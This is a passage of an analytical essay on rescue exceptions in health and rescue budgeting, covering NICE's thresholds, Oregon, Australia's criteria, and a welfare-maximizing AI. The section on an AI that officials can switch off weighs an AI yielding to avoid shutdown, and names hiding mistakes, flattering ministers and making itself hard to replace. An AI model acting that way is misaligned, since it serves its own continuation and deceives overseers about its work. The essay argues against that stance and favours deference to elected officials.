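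Moral hazard and willingness to cooperate are the same reaction to a promise of rescue. In both cases, people take risks they would otherwise have declined, as when a pilot volunteers or a climber tries a harder route because they expect to be rescued. A welfare-maximizing AI should welcome the extra risk if the benefits of the activity outweigh the deaths and rescues it leads to. Those benefits include the climber's enjoyment and a migrant's new life as well as the pilot's usefulness.

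Sometimes a third party profits from the expectation of rescue. Deiana and colleagues suspect that smugglers kept part of the gains from rescue, and a mine owner who expects the state to pay for rescue drilling could similarly save money on roof supports. Billing the owner would reduce that temptation while still getting the miners out. Moral hazard is a much smaller problem in medicine, because hardly anyone risks cancer just because the drugs budget is generous. The problem is most serious in mines, on mountains and at sea, where the arguments from solidarity and cooperation are also strongest.

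### A rescue ordered by an AI

These arguments are about human communities and institutions, and some apply to an AI better than others. The argument from reassurance should apply best, because a sailor in a life raft will hardly care whether an officer or a program sent the helicopter. An AI that answers every distress call, even at three in the morning, might reassure him more than a tired duty officer would. But the AI might also be easier to exploit. Smugglers reportedly learned to follow Mare Nostrum's ships on a public tracking website, and they could plan more reliably around an AI that followed a known rule.

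The belief Richardson and McKie had in mind is harder for an AI to produce, because it is about what the community values. If the AI saves the miner because it predicts that a refusal would upset the public, viewers learn that rescues are good for public morale. They would have better reason to think their community values life if their parliament had told the AI to make such rescues and agreed to pay for them.

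Constitutive solidarity depends even more on who stands with the victim. A Serbian missile brought down David Goldfein's F-16 in 1999. He told Cox and Losey that he still sends Scotch every year to the units that saved him, and that he became close friends with his rescuers and helped some of them through troubles. Goldfein, later the Air Force's chief of staff, also thinks that uncrewed aircraft might one day collect downed aviators from uncontested places almost like taxis. Such a rescue would risk no one else's life, which a maximizer would count heavily in its favor, but it would leave the pilot with no rescuers to thank or befriend.

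In a mine rescue, an AI would probably only authorize the money, while people ran the drill, cooked for the families and waited at the shaft. Most of what Verweij describes could survive this, just as it does when a finance ministry authorizes the money. More would be lost if robots did the drilling and nobody in the town had anything to do.

An AI's refusal to fund a rescue might also damage solidarity less than a minister's. If an elected government abandons a miner, his neighbors may feel that their fellow citizens have abandoned him too, but if an AI does, they can blame the AI and raise the money themselves, as private donors did for part of the cost of the Copiapó rescue. Blaming the AI would be harder if they had voted to put it in charge.

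## Whether refusals cost an institution its authority to set priorities

A patient who trusts a health service expects it to treat her well. She regards it as legitimate if she thinks it has the right to decide, even when she dislikes the decision. She may believe every figure in a committee's report and still object that nobody elected the committee to decide who gets a cancer drug. Lost trust does harm only if it changes many people's behavior, but lost legitimacy can do harm if it leads a single minister to overrule the committee or take away its powers.

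Some defenders of rescue exceptions argue that a body that refuses a visible rescue may lose the power to apply cost-effectiveness to anything, so a small exception could protect all its other decisions. Suppose a committee's decisions give patients 10,000 more QALYs a year than they would get from whatever replaced it. Refusing the £1.8 million mine rescue saves 90 QALYs. If the refusal also raises the chance that the government abolishes the committee for a year by more than 0.9 percentage points, the refusal is a mistake. If abolition would last ten years, the threshold falls to 0.09 points.

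Nobody can measure a political risk of less than one in a thousand, so a nervous official could use this reasoning to justify giving in every time. However, 100 such concessions a year would lose 9,000 QALYs, and the committee would keep its authority but achieve almost none of what that authority was meant to do.

### Oregon's list

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank treatments, and the state would pay for as many as it could afford, starting at the top. The first draft of the ranking, in 1990, relied on cost-effectiveness. Sinclair quotes an analysis by David Hadorn, who found problems on a single page of the 161-page list. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which is usually fatal without treatment, ranked just below dental caps, and surgery for appendicitis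 ranked just below splints for a jaw joint disorder.

The commission suspected faulty data, but Hadorn thought the estimates were reasonable and the ranking followed inevitably from the method. If curing appendicitis costs 150 times as much as capping a tooth and does 150 times as much good, the two treatments are equally cost-effective. The commission had to reorder the list substantially. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, attributes the change to policymakers' and the public's desire to prioritize treatments that might save lives.

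A maximizer could have accepted much of this reordering. The four treatments had nearly identical ratings, so a budget that covered tooth caps would probably have covered appendectomies too. Their order mattered only if the money ran out at about that point on the list.

Oregon is good evidence that people will not accept a strict cost-effectiveness ranking once they have read it. It is weaker evidence that yielding protects an institution's authority, because the commission changed its ranking before the plan took effect, and nobody knows what the legislature would have done otherwise. The commission survived, and the state went on ranking treatments for decades. But putting life-saving treatments first did not satisfy the federal government, whose permission Oregon needed. In 1992 the first Bush administration rejected the plan because its quality-of-life ratings might discriminate against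 disabled people, and Oregon had to revise it again before the Clinton administration approved it in 1993.

### The kidney cancer drugs

In England, politicians were overruling refusals before NICE made any general exception for dying patients. In 2005, health managers in Stoke refused to pay for one patient's Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, questioned the refusal, and the managers reversed it under mounting pressure. Sinclair recounts that other local managers then began to pay for Herceptin too.

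In August 2008 NICE proposed to refuse four drugs for advanced kidney cancer. Per QALY, sunitinib cost about £72,000, sorafenib and temsirolimus about £103,000 each, and bevacizumab about £171,000, while NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000. Patients and doctors protested. The oncologist Jonathan Waxman argued in the *Daily Mail*'s online edition that NICE was killing too many people and must be scrapped, which is the kind of threat to an institution that the argument from authority is about.

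NICE gave way in January 2009, adopting end-of-life criteria that let it accept a cost of up to about £50,000 per QALY if patients had less than two years to live and the drug gave them at least three more months. In March it recommended sunitinib as a first treatment for advanced kidney cancer, and in August it confirmed that it would not recommend the other three drugs. For a while this looked like a model concession, because NICE had kept its ordinary limit for everyone else and could still refuse a drug that cost £103,000 per QALY.

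Politicians bypassed NICE, the body that assesses whether drugs are worth their cost to England's health service. Before the 2010 election, the Conservatives promised to pay for cancer drugs that the health service would not fund. From April 2011, their coalition government gave a new Cancer Drugs Fund £200 million a year. The fund could buy drugs that NICE had rejected as too expensive, and by 2014–15 it was spending more than £400 million a year. In 2016 the government reorganized the fund and gave NICE a central role. It now pays for promising drugs temporarily while companies collect better evidence.

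The fund is some evidence against the view that a small exception prevents conflict for long, because ministers bypassed NICE about two years after it had made one. NICE regained its influence because the fund overspent, not because of a further concession. The episode does suggest a more modest reason for a body to write its own exception. NICE's version had a ceiling and conditions, whereas the politicians' version allowed drugs at almost any cost per QALY. If an exception is going to be made, a maximizer would prefer that it be written by a body that weighs the costs.

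### From end of life to severity

In 2022, after a public consultation, NICE replaced the end-of-life criteria with a weighting for severe disease. It now multiplies the QALYs from a drug by 1.2 for diseases of medium severity and by 1.7 for the most severe. With the old upper limit of £30,000, the weights allowed up to £36,000 or £51,000 per unweighted QALY. Patients no longer had to be close to death, so people with cystic fibrosis could benefit too. By July 2024, NICE had recommended 79 percent of the cancer drugs it assessed under the new methods, compared with 78 percent under the previous ones.

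Some drugs lost out despite the averages. A cancer drug that would have qualified for £50,000 under the old criteria might now get only the smaller weighting. Enhertu, a drug for a form of advanced breast cancer, became the test case. In July 2024 NICE refused it for about 1,000 patients, its first refusal of a breast cancer drug in six years, and blamed the manufacturers for not offering a fair price. The manufacturers replied that NICE had wrongly classified the disease as one of medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*. The dispute had shifted from whether to make an exception to where its boundaries should be.

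Patient groups, celebrities and some members of Parliament campaigned for two years for Enhertu, a breast cancer drug that extends life by around seven months. NICE recommended it in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) attributes the decision to a higher cost limit and a new way of scoring quality of life that favors life-extending drugs. The head of the charity Breast Cancer Now called the decision momentous and, in the same statement, called for a fix to a "broken system."

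Patient groups exist to ask for treatment, and they would probably have campaigned just as hard over Enhertu if NICE had never conceded anything, so the dispute is weak evidence that every concession leads to another demand. It is better evidence that a rescue exception is difficult to narrow, because patients compare a new rule with the one it replaced, and those who lose by the change can be identified.

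### Ministers take control of the limit

The ordinary limit held for much longer than the exceptions did. NICE points out that no government had changed its core threshold in the 26 years since its creation, although they had allowed it to pay more for severe and very rare diseases. A defender of rescue exceptions could reasonably take this as the best evidence in their favor, because the exceptions relieved pressure over those diseases while the limit on everything else stayed the same, even as inflation made it stricter every year.

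In December 2025, the government announced that the threshold would rise to its present range of £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (pharmaphorum, 2026) explains that Britain agreed to pay 25 percent more for new medicines so that British medicines could enter the United States without tariffs. NICE (2025) said the change was meant to improve conditions for drug companies in Britain and expected it to allow three to five more medicines a year. To carry it out, ministers gave themselves the power to set the threshold, and NICE began using the new one in April 2026.

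After 17 years of concessions to dying and severely ill patients, NICE lost control of its cost-effectiveness threshold, mainly because of pressure over trade. Breast Cancer Now had campaigned for a higher threshold, and public anger about Enhertu may have made the change easier to justify to the public. But no plausible rescue exception would have protected NICE from pressure over American tariffs.

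The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarizes 203 responses to the public consultation on the new power. The most prominent worry was political interference. Many businesses wanted the power to go further, so that ministers could also change how NICE values future benefits or make it count effects on the wider economy. The government refused, arguing that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a matter for elected politicians, while NICE should decide its other methods on the evidence. This is a respectable view of legitimacy, and it implies that NICE should never have had the power over the threshold that it lost.

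Others thought the government had made NICE less legitimate. Two campaign groups threatened to sue, calling the new power "unlawful and undemocratic" (Pye, 2026, *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence*). *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (Dearden, 2026) accused ministers of putting Donald Trump and the drug industry ahead of patients. The argument that refusals cost an institution its authority usually considers only people who are angry about refusals. A body that pays too much can also lose support, although the patients who lose care are harder to organize because nobody knows who they are. The drug industry could more easily describe the patients who would gain, and in November 2026 its trade association estimated that 15,000 a year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit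 from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

### An exception that NICE does not admit

NICE says that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, which it defines as a desire to help one identifiable person in mortal danger at any cost. Charlton thinks this definition is unusually narrow and that NICE's program for very rare diseases acts in line with the rule as most people understand it. Ten of the program's first 13 drugs were for conditions that considerably shorten life. The most common condition affected about 250 people nationwide, and one treatment was expected to go to a single patient a year. Patients and carers also give evidence, so committee members hear directly from an unusually large share of the people they might help.

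NICE eventually recommended all 13 drugs, but in ten cases its first draft withheld a recommendation. In nine of those ten, the final approval came with a discount or another agreement with the manufacturer. One of the nine drugs treats a brain disease that kills children by early adolescence, and NICE declined to recommend it twice before agreeing. The program therefore pays far more than the ordinary limit but keeps some power to bargain, which it would lose if it had to approve every drug at whatever price the company asked.

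Charlton doubts that the rule of rescue is why NICE prioritizes these drugs. She objects that NICE has not fully explained what else could justify spending so much on so few people. NICE bases its claim to fairness largely on its procedures, which include publishing its reasons. By disowning the rule without giving an adequate alternative, it fails to meet its own standard for a fair and transparent decision-maker. An exception can thus weaken the legitimacy it was supposed to protect if the institution making it will not explain its purpose.

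The program has also created a boundary between the ordinary limit and the one for very rare diseases, which is several times higher. A patient whose disease is slightly too common does not qualify for the higher limit. When respondents to the 2026 consultation named other parts of NICE's methods that needed attention, they most often mentioned this "cliff edge".

### Australia and Germany

Other countries have the same conflict, perhaps because people can picture a rescue more easily than a gain in efficiency. Specialists who compare treatments for a living get used to making the comparison in the abstract, but most of the public they work for has not.

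Australia gives its drug committee more discretion than NICE has. The committee considers cost per QALY without announcing a fixed limit, and its guidelines include written criteria for rescue cases. Still, after the committee declined to recommend Herceptin for advanced breast cancer, the government set up a separate program in 2001 to pay for it, similar to the Cancer Drugs Fund.

Germany has tried to avoid comparing diseases. In 2009 its assessment institute adopted a method called the efficiency frontier, in which analysts plot the costs and benefits of the existing treatments for one disease. The price of additional benefit among the best of those treatments sets a ceiling for a new drug. A new cancer drug is therefore compared with older cancer drugs, not with hip replacements, and no official has to announce what a year of life is worth. Cost-effectiveness plays only a secondary role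 in German decisions, however, and the institute now seems to have moved away from the method.

| Country | How it limits spending on drugs | How it makes room for rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Considers cost per QALY, with no fixed public limit | Written criteria, applied with discretion |
| England | Published limit per QALY | Extra weight for severe disease and a separate limit for very rare diseases |
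| Germany | Mostly compares treatments for the same disease | Seldom refuses an effective drug on cost alone |

German officials have less trouble defending refusals because they make fewer of them. But a maximizer wants authority to move money from less effective treatments to more effective ones, and an institution that never compares cancer drugs with hip replacements can't do much of that. A maximizer would find Australian-style vagueness more tempting because it might calm the public with less loss of health than a generous exception, though it also makes it harder to check whether the committee is treating patients consistently.

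### An AI that officials can switch off

All these bodies consisted of people with legal powers. Taking control of a single number at NICE required a consultation and new regulations, and took more than three months. A health service could switch off an AI in an afternoon. If the AI refused to rescue the miner, the minister could easily look decisive by switching it off. An AI is therefore probably at greater risk of losing its authority than a committee is, which strengthens the case for a rescue exception.

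How much an AI should give up to avoid being switched off depends on what would replace it, so an AI that assumed it was irreplaceable would make far too many concessions. The committee in the earlier example was worth 10,000 QALYs a year because the alternative was much worse. If the health service would simply install another model that allocated money almost as well, the difference might be 200 QALYs a year. Making an exception for the miner would then be worth the 90 QALYs given up only if refusing raised the chance of a year-long replacement by at least 45 percentage points.

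Whether the AI allocates money or only advises also matters. A minister can reject one recommendation from an adviser and accept the next 50. An adviser that expects to be overruled about the miner can report that the rescue would deprive other patients of 90 QALYs net and let the minister decide. Misstating the figure to stay popular would not help patients, and ministers who found out would have less reason to believe the adviser's other figures.

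The AI's motive is a harder problem, because an AI that yields in order to stay in charge values staying in charge. If it will give up 90 QALYs to keep its position, it might also hide an embarrassing mistake, flatter the minister, or make itself difficult to replace. It could take each step as sincerely as Yudkowsky's revolutionary seeks power, since it could calculate that everyone was better off with it in charge. Popular rescues might also persuade the public to give the AI wider powers, so a habit of yielding could increase its power as well as preserve it.

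A decent reply is that a welfare maximizer has to count the consequences of being replaced, just as it counts the price of drilling equipment. It would be odd to demand that it ignore such a large effect of its decisions. We would call the head of a health agency sensible for giving way on a few cases to save the agency. An AI that changes course when the public objects also seems to be the kind of AI people should want.

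But that last point conflates two reasons for yielding. An AI can yield because the people it works for are entitled to decide, or so that they won't take away its power to decide. Both kinds of AI would act the same way in the miner's case, but they would differ if officials wanted to shut the system down, since only the first has no stake in talking them out of it. A strict maximizer cannot treat the public's entitlement as a basic moral fact, but it could adopt deference as a rule because people have no reliable way to check its motives and have good reason to fear an AI of the second kind.

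On balance, the argument from authority is a fair reason for a government to give its AI a rescue exception, but a poor one for the AI to adopt an exception itself. Ministers can decide how much they will pay above the ordinary limit, announce it and answer for it at the next election. They can set that limit before anyone goes underground, so the AI doesn't need to protect its own position even if an emergency happens overnight.

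## What a rescue exception costs and how much trust would repay it

When a government fixes its rescue limit in advance, the right limit for a welfare maximizer depends on how much health a rescue takes from other patients and how much health people would lose by avoiding the service after a refusal. Economists have estimated the loss to other patients. Nobody has measured the harm a refusal does through lost trust, but we can work out how large it would have to be to make the rescue worth funding.

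### The break-even trust effect

The direct loss from a rescue is its cost divided by the displacement rate, minus the QALYs it gains. In an invented example, a rescue costs £3 million and gives the victim 30 QALYs. At £15,000 per displaced QALY, other patients lose 200 QALYs, so the net loss is 170 QALYs.

The benefit of the rescue is the harm that a refusal would have caused. To estimate it, multiply the chance that the refusal becomes known (*d*), the number of people affected (*N*), the share of them who change their behavior (*s*) and the QALYs that each of those people loses (*h*). If *C* is the cost, *k* the displacement rate and *Q* the QALYs gained, the exception pays only when

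*d* × *N* × *s* × *h* > *C*/*k* − *Q*

The value of *s* at which the two sides are equal is the break-even trust effect, the smallest change in people's behavior that would repay the lost welfare:

*s* = (*C*/*k* − *Q*) / (*d* × *N* × *h*)

Suppose the service has a million patients, a refusal has a 50 percent chance of becoming known, and each patient who withdraws loses an average of 0.05 QALY, or about 18 days of full health. That would be the average if one in 200 of them missed an early diagnosis and lost ten years. If a known refusal made every patient withdraw, the expected harm would be 25,000 QALYs. The 170 QALYs lost by the rescue are 0.68 percent of that, so the rescue does more good than harm if a known refusal would raise the share of patients who withdraw by more than 0.68 percentage points, or 6,800 people. If the chance of discovery were only 1 percent, the increase would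 have to exceed 34 points, so a maximizer would have an obvious incentive to refuse quietly.

An effect of 0.68 points is small enough to be plausible, but an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people could not detect it. Attendance records for a million patients would be precise enough, but a bad flu season or a new booking system could easily change attendance by as much. The assumed harm to each person who withdraws is just as uncertain. If the average loss is 0.01 QALY, the break-even effect rises to 3.4 points, and if it is 0.2 QALY, the break-even effect falls to 0.17 points.

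*s* should be the share of patients who would withdraw after a refusal minus the share who would withdraw after a rescue, because some people dislike exceptions. McHugh, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Extending life for people with a terminal illness*, asked people in Britain to rank 49 statements about expensive treatment for the dying. They found three outlooks, one of which favored value for money and no special cases. Their method doesn't measure how common each outlook is, but they also report that only 10 of 29 members of NICE's Citizens Council accepted paying above the ordinary limit to extend life. If 2 percent of patients would withdraw after a refusal and 1.5 percent after a rescue, *s* is half a percentage point, which is too small to justify the £3 million rescue.

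Reassurance and solidarity can make up part of the loss. If seeing the rescue is worth 100 QALYs to the public, trust has to make up only the remaining 70, and the break-even effect falls to 0.28 points. A maximizer must avoid counting the same benefit twice, since someone may keep going to the doctor because they feel reassured.

### How reliable the displacement rate is

The £15,000 figure rests largely on research that began with differences in spending between parts of England. In a report on how to estimate NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) compared what local health bodies spent on 23 groups of diseases with how many people died of them, then converted the effect of extra spending on deaths into years of life and QALYs. Their best estimate was £12,936 per QALY at 2008 spending levels. They put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000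 at 89 percent, and below £30,000 at 97 percent. They thought their best estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

The Office of Health Economics, a research organization, was less confident, objecting that a shortage of data had forced the researchers to rely on many strong assumptions (OHE, 2015). An earlier analysis by Claxton's group had put the figure for the same year at £18,317, so revising the analysis changed it by almost 30 percent. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, reply that later estimates have converged remarkably across methods and data. However, *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* points out that a core group of authors produced the main estimates, which makes their agreement less reassuring than agreement between rivals would be.

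Vallejo-Torres and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that an extra £1 billion a year spent on medicines would cause around 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That works out at about £8,300 per QALY. The £3 million rescue fares as follows at different rates, with a million patients, a 50 percent chance of discovery and 0.05 QALY lost by each patient who withdraws:

| Displacement rate | Net loss in QALYs | Break-even trust effect |
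|---|---|---|
| £8,300 | 331 | 1.33 points |
| £12,936 | 202 | 0.81 points |
| £15,000 | 170 | 0.68 points |
| £20,000 | 120 | 0.48 points |
| £30,000 | 70 | 0.28 points |

Across this range, the break-even effect changes by a factor of less than five, compared with a factor of 50 when the chance of discovery fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Further debate about the displacement rate is unlikely to settle whether the exception is worthwhile, because the uncertainty about trust is much greater.

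### From one rescue to a hundred

A rule of rescue covers every case like the first one. If the service carries out 100 such rescues a year, it spends £300 million and loses 17,000 QALYs. Even if everyone knows about the policy, so that *d* is 1, the exception has to keep 34 percent of the patients from withdrawing. The figure is the same for a single refusal with a 1 percent chance of discovery, because multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect on the formula as dividing the chance of discovery by 100.

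Each additional rescue displaces more care, but the service still has only a million patients to lose. Someone who stopped going to screening after the first refusal can't stop again after the fiftieth. For the policy to break even, each of the 100 refusals would have to drive away another 3,400 people. This could happen, since patients who forgave one refusal might not forgive ten, and those who had withdrawn might stay away for longer. But people also get used to refusals, and by the fiftieth most patients would know what to expect.

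The break-even effect also depends on the number of rescues relative to the number of people whose trust is at stake. For a hundred rescues a year among 60 million people, it would be only 0.57 points. An AI that runs a national service has more trust to protect than a local hospital does, but it would also carry out more rescues, because all its copies would make the same exception.

The displacement rate may also fall as spending on rescues rises, because a service under pressure has to cut more valuable care. Claxton and colleagues found that changes in spending affected health more where local bodies were under more financial strain, and concluded that the health service should apply a lower limit to treatments that add more to its costs. If £300 million of rescues pushed the displacement rate down to £12,000, the annual loss would be 22,000 QALYs instead of 17,000, and the break-even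 effect would be 44 points.

### What expensive treatments have displaced

NICE's exception for dying patients, which it adopted after the protests over kidney cancer drugs, illustrates the losses in practice. McHugh and colleagues report an estimate by the health economists Collins and Latimer, who studied NICE's decisions from 2009 to 2011. The drugs approved under the exception cost about £549 million a year. Collins and Latimer put the loss at 5,933 QALYs if every £30,000 spent displaces one QALY elsewhere, or 15,098 if every £20,000 does. These must be net losses, because £549 million would displace 18,300 QALYs at the £30,000 rate. The difference implies that the dying patients gained roughly 12,400 QALYs.

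At £15,000 per QALY, the same drugs would cause a net loss of about 24,000 QALYs a year. If each person who withdraws loses 0.05 QALY, the exception would have to keep about 485,000 people a year from withdrawing to offset that loss, or 0.9 percent of England's population at the time. The protests of 2008 are poor evidence of an effect that large, because people who are angry often still go to their medical appointments.

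Catchpole (2013), a director of the drug industry's trade association, called the estimate's assumptions "highly simplistic" in *Analysis of the impact of extending end of life treatments*. He discussed only one of them, that the public gives no special priority to dying patients. He cited a survey in which over a third of respondents would rather treat people with 18 months to live than people with 60 months, nearly double the share with the opposite preference. His point about public opinion is reasonable, but it doesn't change the number of QALYs that other patients lose.

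Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, applied the same loss formula to drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, which produced the estimate that new drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs for patients in England. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so the result depends heavily on the displacement rate. At a displacement rate of £30,000 per QALY, the loss becomes a gain of about the same size. At £15,000, 69 percent of the 339 recommendations studied reduced total health.

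Cancer drugs caused most of the net loss, gaining 0.64 million QALYs and displacing 1.51 million. For example, NICE approved Herceptin for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY, so other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one gained. Drugs against infections gained more QALYs than they displaced, at a median cost of £6,478 per QALY. Infections can also be fatal, so a treatment can save lives without costing a premium.

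These calculations may slightly understate the value of drugs, because a drug usually becomes much cheaper when its patent expires. In a worked example in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals*, the later savings outweigh the early losses unless the approval limit exceeds £50,000 per QALY. But Naci and colleagues found that only 35 of the 183 drugs they studied had cheaper copies by the end of 2020, and allowing for the lower prices barely changed their result. Spending on a mine rescue brings no similar savings later, because each collapse requires drilling a new hole.

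Some of the treatments with the highest prices per QALY cause the smallest total losses. Charlton calculates that NICE's program for very rare diseases may displace between 6 and 60 QALYs for each one it gains. One treatment in the program, Strimvelis, is for children born with almost no working immune system, who typically die before school age if untreated. The manufacturer expected one patient a year, who would gain 14 to 19.6 QALYs at less than £120,506 per QALY. If every £15,000 spent displaces one QALY, the net loss is at most about 140 QALYs a year.

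| Treatments | Approximate cost per QALY | Multiple of the £15,000 displacement rate | Net loss per year in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs, 2000–2020 | £35,500 | 2.4 | 41,000 |
| Drugs under the end-of-life exception | £44,400 | 3.0 | 24,000 |
| Strimvelis | Up to £120,500 | Up to 8.0 | Up to 140 |

The cancer and end-of-life figures overlap, and many of the cancer drugs needed no exception. Still, the comparison suggests that a maximizer should worry less about the price of one child's treatment than about a moderate premium for thousands of patients. Strimvelis is also the clearest example of a rescue among these cases, so refusing it would probably damage trust the most.

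### Where the premium should stop

A rescue exception can be worthwhile overall and still include too many rescues. Suppose the first rescue of the year preserves enough trust to save 480 QALYs, and each further rescue preserves half as much as the one before. Each rescue also causes a direct net loss of 170 QALYs, as in the earlier example.

| Rescue | QALYs saved through trust | Net effect of this rescue | Running total |
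|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | +310 | 310 |
| 2 | 240 | +70 | 380 |
| 3 | 120 | −50 | 330 |
| 4 | 60 | −110 | 220 |
| 5 | 30 | −140 | 80 |
| 6 | 15 | −155 | −75 |

A maximizer would stop after two rescues. An official who funded five could truthfully report a gain of 80 QALYs overall, even though the last three rescues wasted 300. Evidence that an exception is beneficial on average is therefore no reason to extend it to more rescues.

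The same reasoning limits how much to spend on each rescue. If a rescue gains *Q* QALYs for the victim and preserves *B* QALYs through trust, the highest premium worth paying is 1 + *B*/*Q* times the displacement rate. For the second rescue in the table, the premium is 1 + 240/30, or nine, which allows a cost of up to about £4 million. For the fourth it is three, which allows £1.35 million. As the effect on trust approaches zero, the premium approaches one, and the victim's QALYs alone have to justify the cost.

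The test also applies while a rescue is under way. Another £1 million of drilling displaces about 67 QALYs. If it raises the miner's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, it gains 15 QALYs on average, and the trust it builds has to produce the other 52. The first drill shows the public that the service is making a serious effort, but a third may add little to that impression.

A health service may be paying a premium before it makes any exception. NICE's ordinary limit is now 1.7 to 2.3 times the displacement rate, so officials who measured their rescue premium from that limit would underestimate what they were taking from other patients. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues also warn that a higher limit lets companies charge more for medicines they would have sold for less. The owner of the only suitable drill could do the same if he knew that the government would pay nine times the usual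 rate.

English officials have tried several ways of capping their exceptions. NICE first proposed limiting its exception for dying patients to drugs for no more than about 7,000 new patients a year. The final version required only a small patient population, and *NICE and Fair* records that NICE dropped even this condition in 2016. When NICE replaced the exception with a severity weighting, it aimed to limit the total cost instead. *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, published by the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, says the new weighting was meant to cost the health service the same as the exception had. The ABPI objected that patients would miss out unnecessarily. A cap on total cost suits a maximizer better than a cap on patients per drug, because 50 drugs for 5,000 patients each could all meet the per-drug cap, and together they would no longer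 be a rare exception.

A simple annual quota, however, would make rescue depend on when an accident happens. If the service pays for only the first two rescues each year, a miner trapped in November may die because two others had accidents in March. His family would have good reason to complain, and refusing him might damage trust more than never having promised rescues. It is safer to limit the exception to rare types of case and base the budget on how often they occur.

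### Australia's written criteria

Australia tries to limit its exception in this way. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) advises the government on which drugs to subsidize. PBAC's *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* (2016) sets out four conditions, all of which a drug has to meet:

- Patients have no alternative treatment in Australia, whether a drug or anything else.
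- The disease is severe and progressive, and doctors expect it to cause premature death.
- Only a very small number of patients have it.
- The drug improves their condition enough to qualify as a rescue.

The rule carries more weight if patients are younger, closer to death or fewer in number, or if the drug helps them more. The committee considers the rule only when it would otherwise reject the drug, and even then the rule may not change the decision. A maximizer would like this order because the committee has to look at the ordinary calculation before it makes an exception.

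Most of the conditions also fit the formula. Refusing a patient who has no alternative looks most like abandonment, so it probably does the most damage to trust. A small number of patients limits the total loss, and a large improvement increases the QALYs gained. PBAC deliberately keeps the rule narrow because it thinks applying the rule to more drugs would reduce the rule's average influence on each decision. This reason concerns the committee's deliberations rather than the public's trust, but it leads to the same restriction.

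The rule requires that patients have no alternative, so once the committee accepts one drug under it, a second drug for the same disease can't qualify. That is reasonable if the second drug costs more, because refusing it leaves nobody without treatment. But PBAC admits that the rule causes difficulty when a company asks for a listing on the ground that its drug works as well as the first and costs no more. A maximizer would want to accept the second drug in that case, because it is easier to bargain with two sellers than with one.

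The criteria set no maximum price or annual budget. Each disease may be very rare, but there are thousands of rare diseases, so the total cost could grow without any single drug breaking the rules. Bargaining limits spending somewhat. PBAC's *Guidelines for Initiation of Stakeholder Meetings* describes talks with companies, doctors and patient groups. The talks aim to restrict a drug to the patients for whom it offers the best value, even if that value would normally be unacceptable. If an AI applied such criteria, its designers would have to define "very small" or let the AI define it. A numerical definition would be easier for outsiders to check.

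WATAG's *Rule of Rescue* (2019), which advises public hospitals in Western Australia, sets out a looser version. It adapts the same four conditions to requests for individual patients. It also extends the rule from diseases that cause premature death to those that cause severe illness, loss of function or a poorer quality of life, which could cover many patients. But it calls for a cost estimate based on how long treatment will last and how many patients may need it, and suggests that senior managers approve the most expensive requests. Once a hospital has treated one patient under the rule, later patients in similar circumstances should be eligible too, so the estimate has to include people who have not yet fallen ill.

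## Whether people can rely on a known maximizer, and whether it may make secret exceptions

Suppose a government puts an AI in charge of sea rescue, and everyone knows that it maximizes welfare. A woman who plans to sail alone across the Southern Ocean wants to know whether it will send a ship if she capsizes. It will if the rescue itself would produce a net gain in welfare, or if leaving her would damage trust enough to outweigh a net loss. She can't tell in advance whether either condition will hold. The indirect argument defends rescue exceptions as a way to keep people's trust, but people may not trust an agent that makes exceptions only when doing so maximizes welfare.

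She has even less to rely on if no one would ever learn that the AI had left her to drown, because then refusing to send a ship wouldn't reduce anyone's trust in it.

### Promises from an act-utilitarian

The philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfect act-utilitarians could not make promises to one another. An act-utilitarian judges each act by its own results, and keeping a promise does good largely because someone is relying on it. So he has a reason to keep his word only if the other person expects him to, and she will expect him to only if she thinks he has a reason. His reason and her expectation each depend on the other, and neither has an independent basis. According to Peped's *Summary*, a text for philosophy students, the same circularity undermines truth-telling. A society of perfect act-utilitarians would therefore lose the benefits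 of both practices, a very bad result by its own standard.

Hodgson also considered a single act-utilitarian living among ordinary people who know he is one. They rely on him less than on a neighbor who simply keeps his word, so he misses some good results that the neighbor can achieve. A welfare-maximizing AI would be in the same position.

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises in his description of the example. But rational people can also know how others usually behave. Suppose two rescue teams must search the same valley to succeed, and the first leaves a note saying "north." If all they know is that both want the best result, the second team can't be sure that the note means north. If both teams also know that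 their notes have always been truthful, the second team goes north, so the first has a good reason to write the truth.

One can object that Lewis assumes a habit of truthfulness without explaining how utilitarians could have started it. The objection is fair for a society of perfect utilitarians, but it matters less for an AI, which would join a society where people already make promises and rely on them.

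Existing expectations give a maximizer a reason to keep a promise, but that reason can be outweighed. Suppose the AI has promised to save people like the miner whose £1.8 million rescue loses 90 QALYs on net. Breaking the promise loses 120 QALYs if everyone relies on it, and proportionately less if fewer people do. The AI then keeps the promise only if more than three-quarters of the public rely on it. Whether people expect the AI to keep the promise or break it, their expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling.

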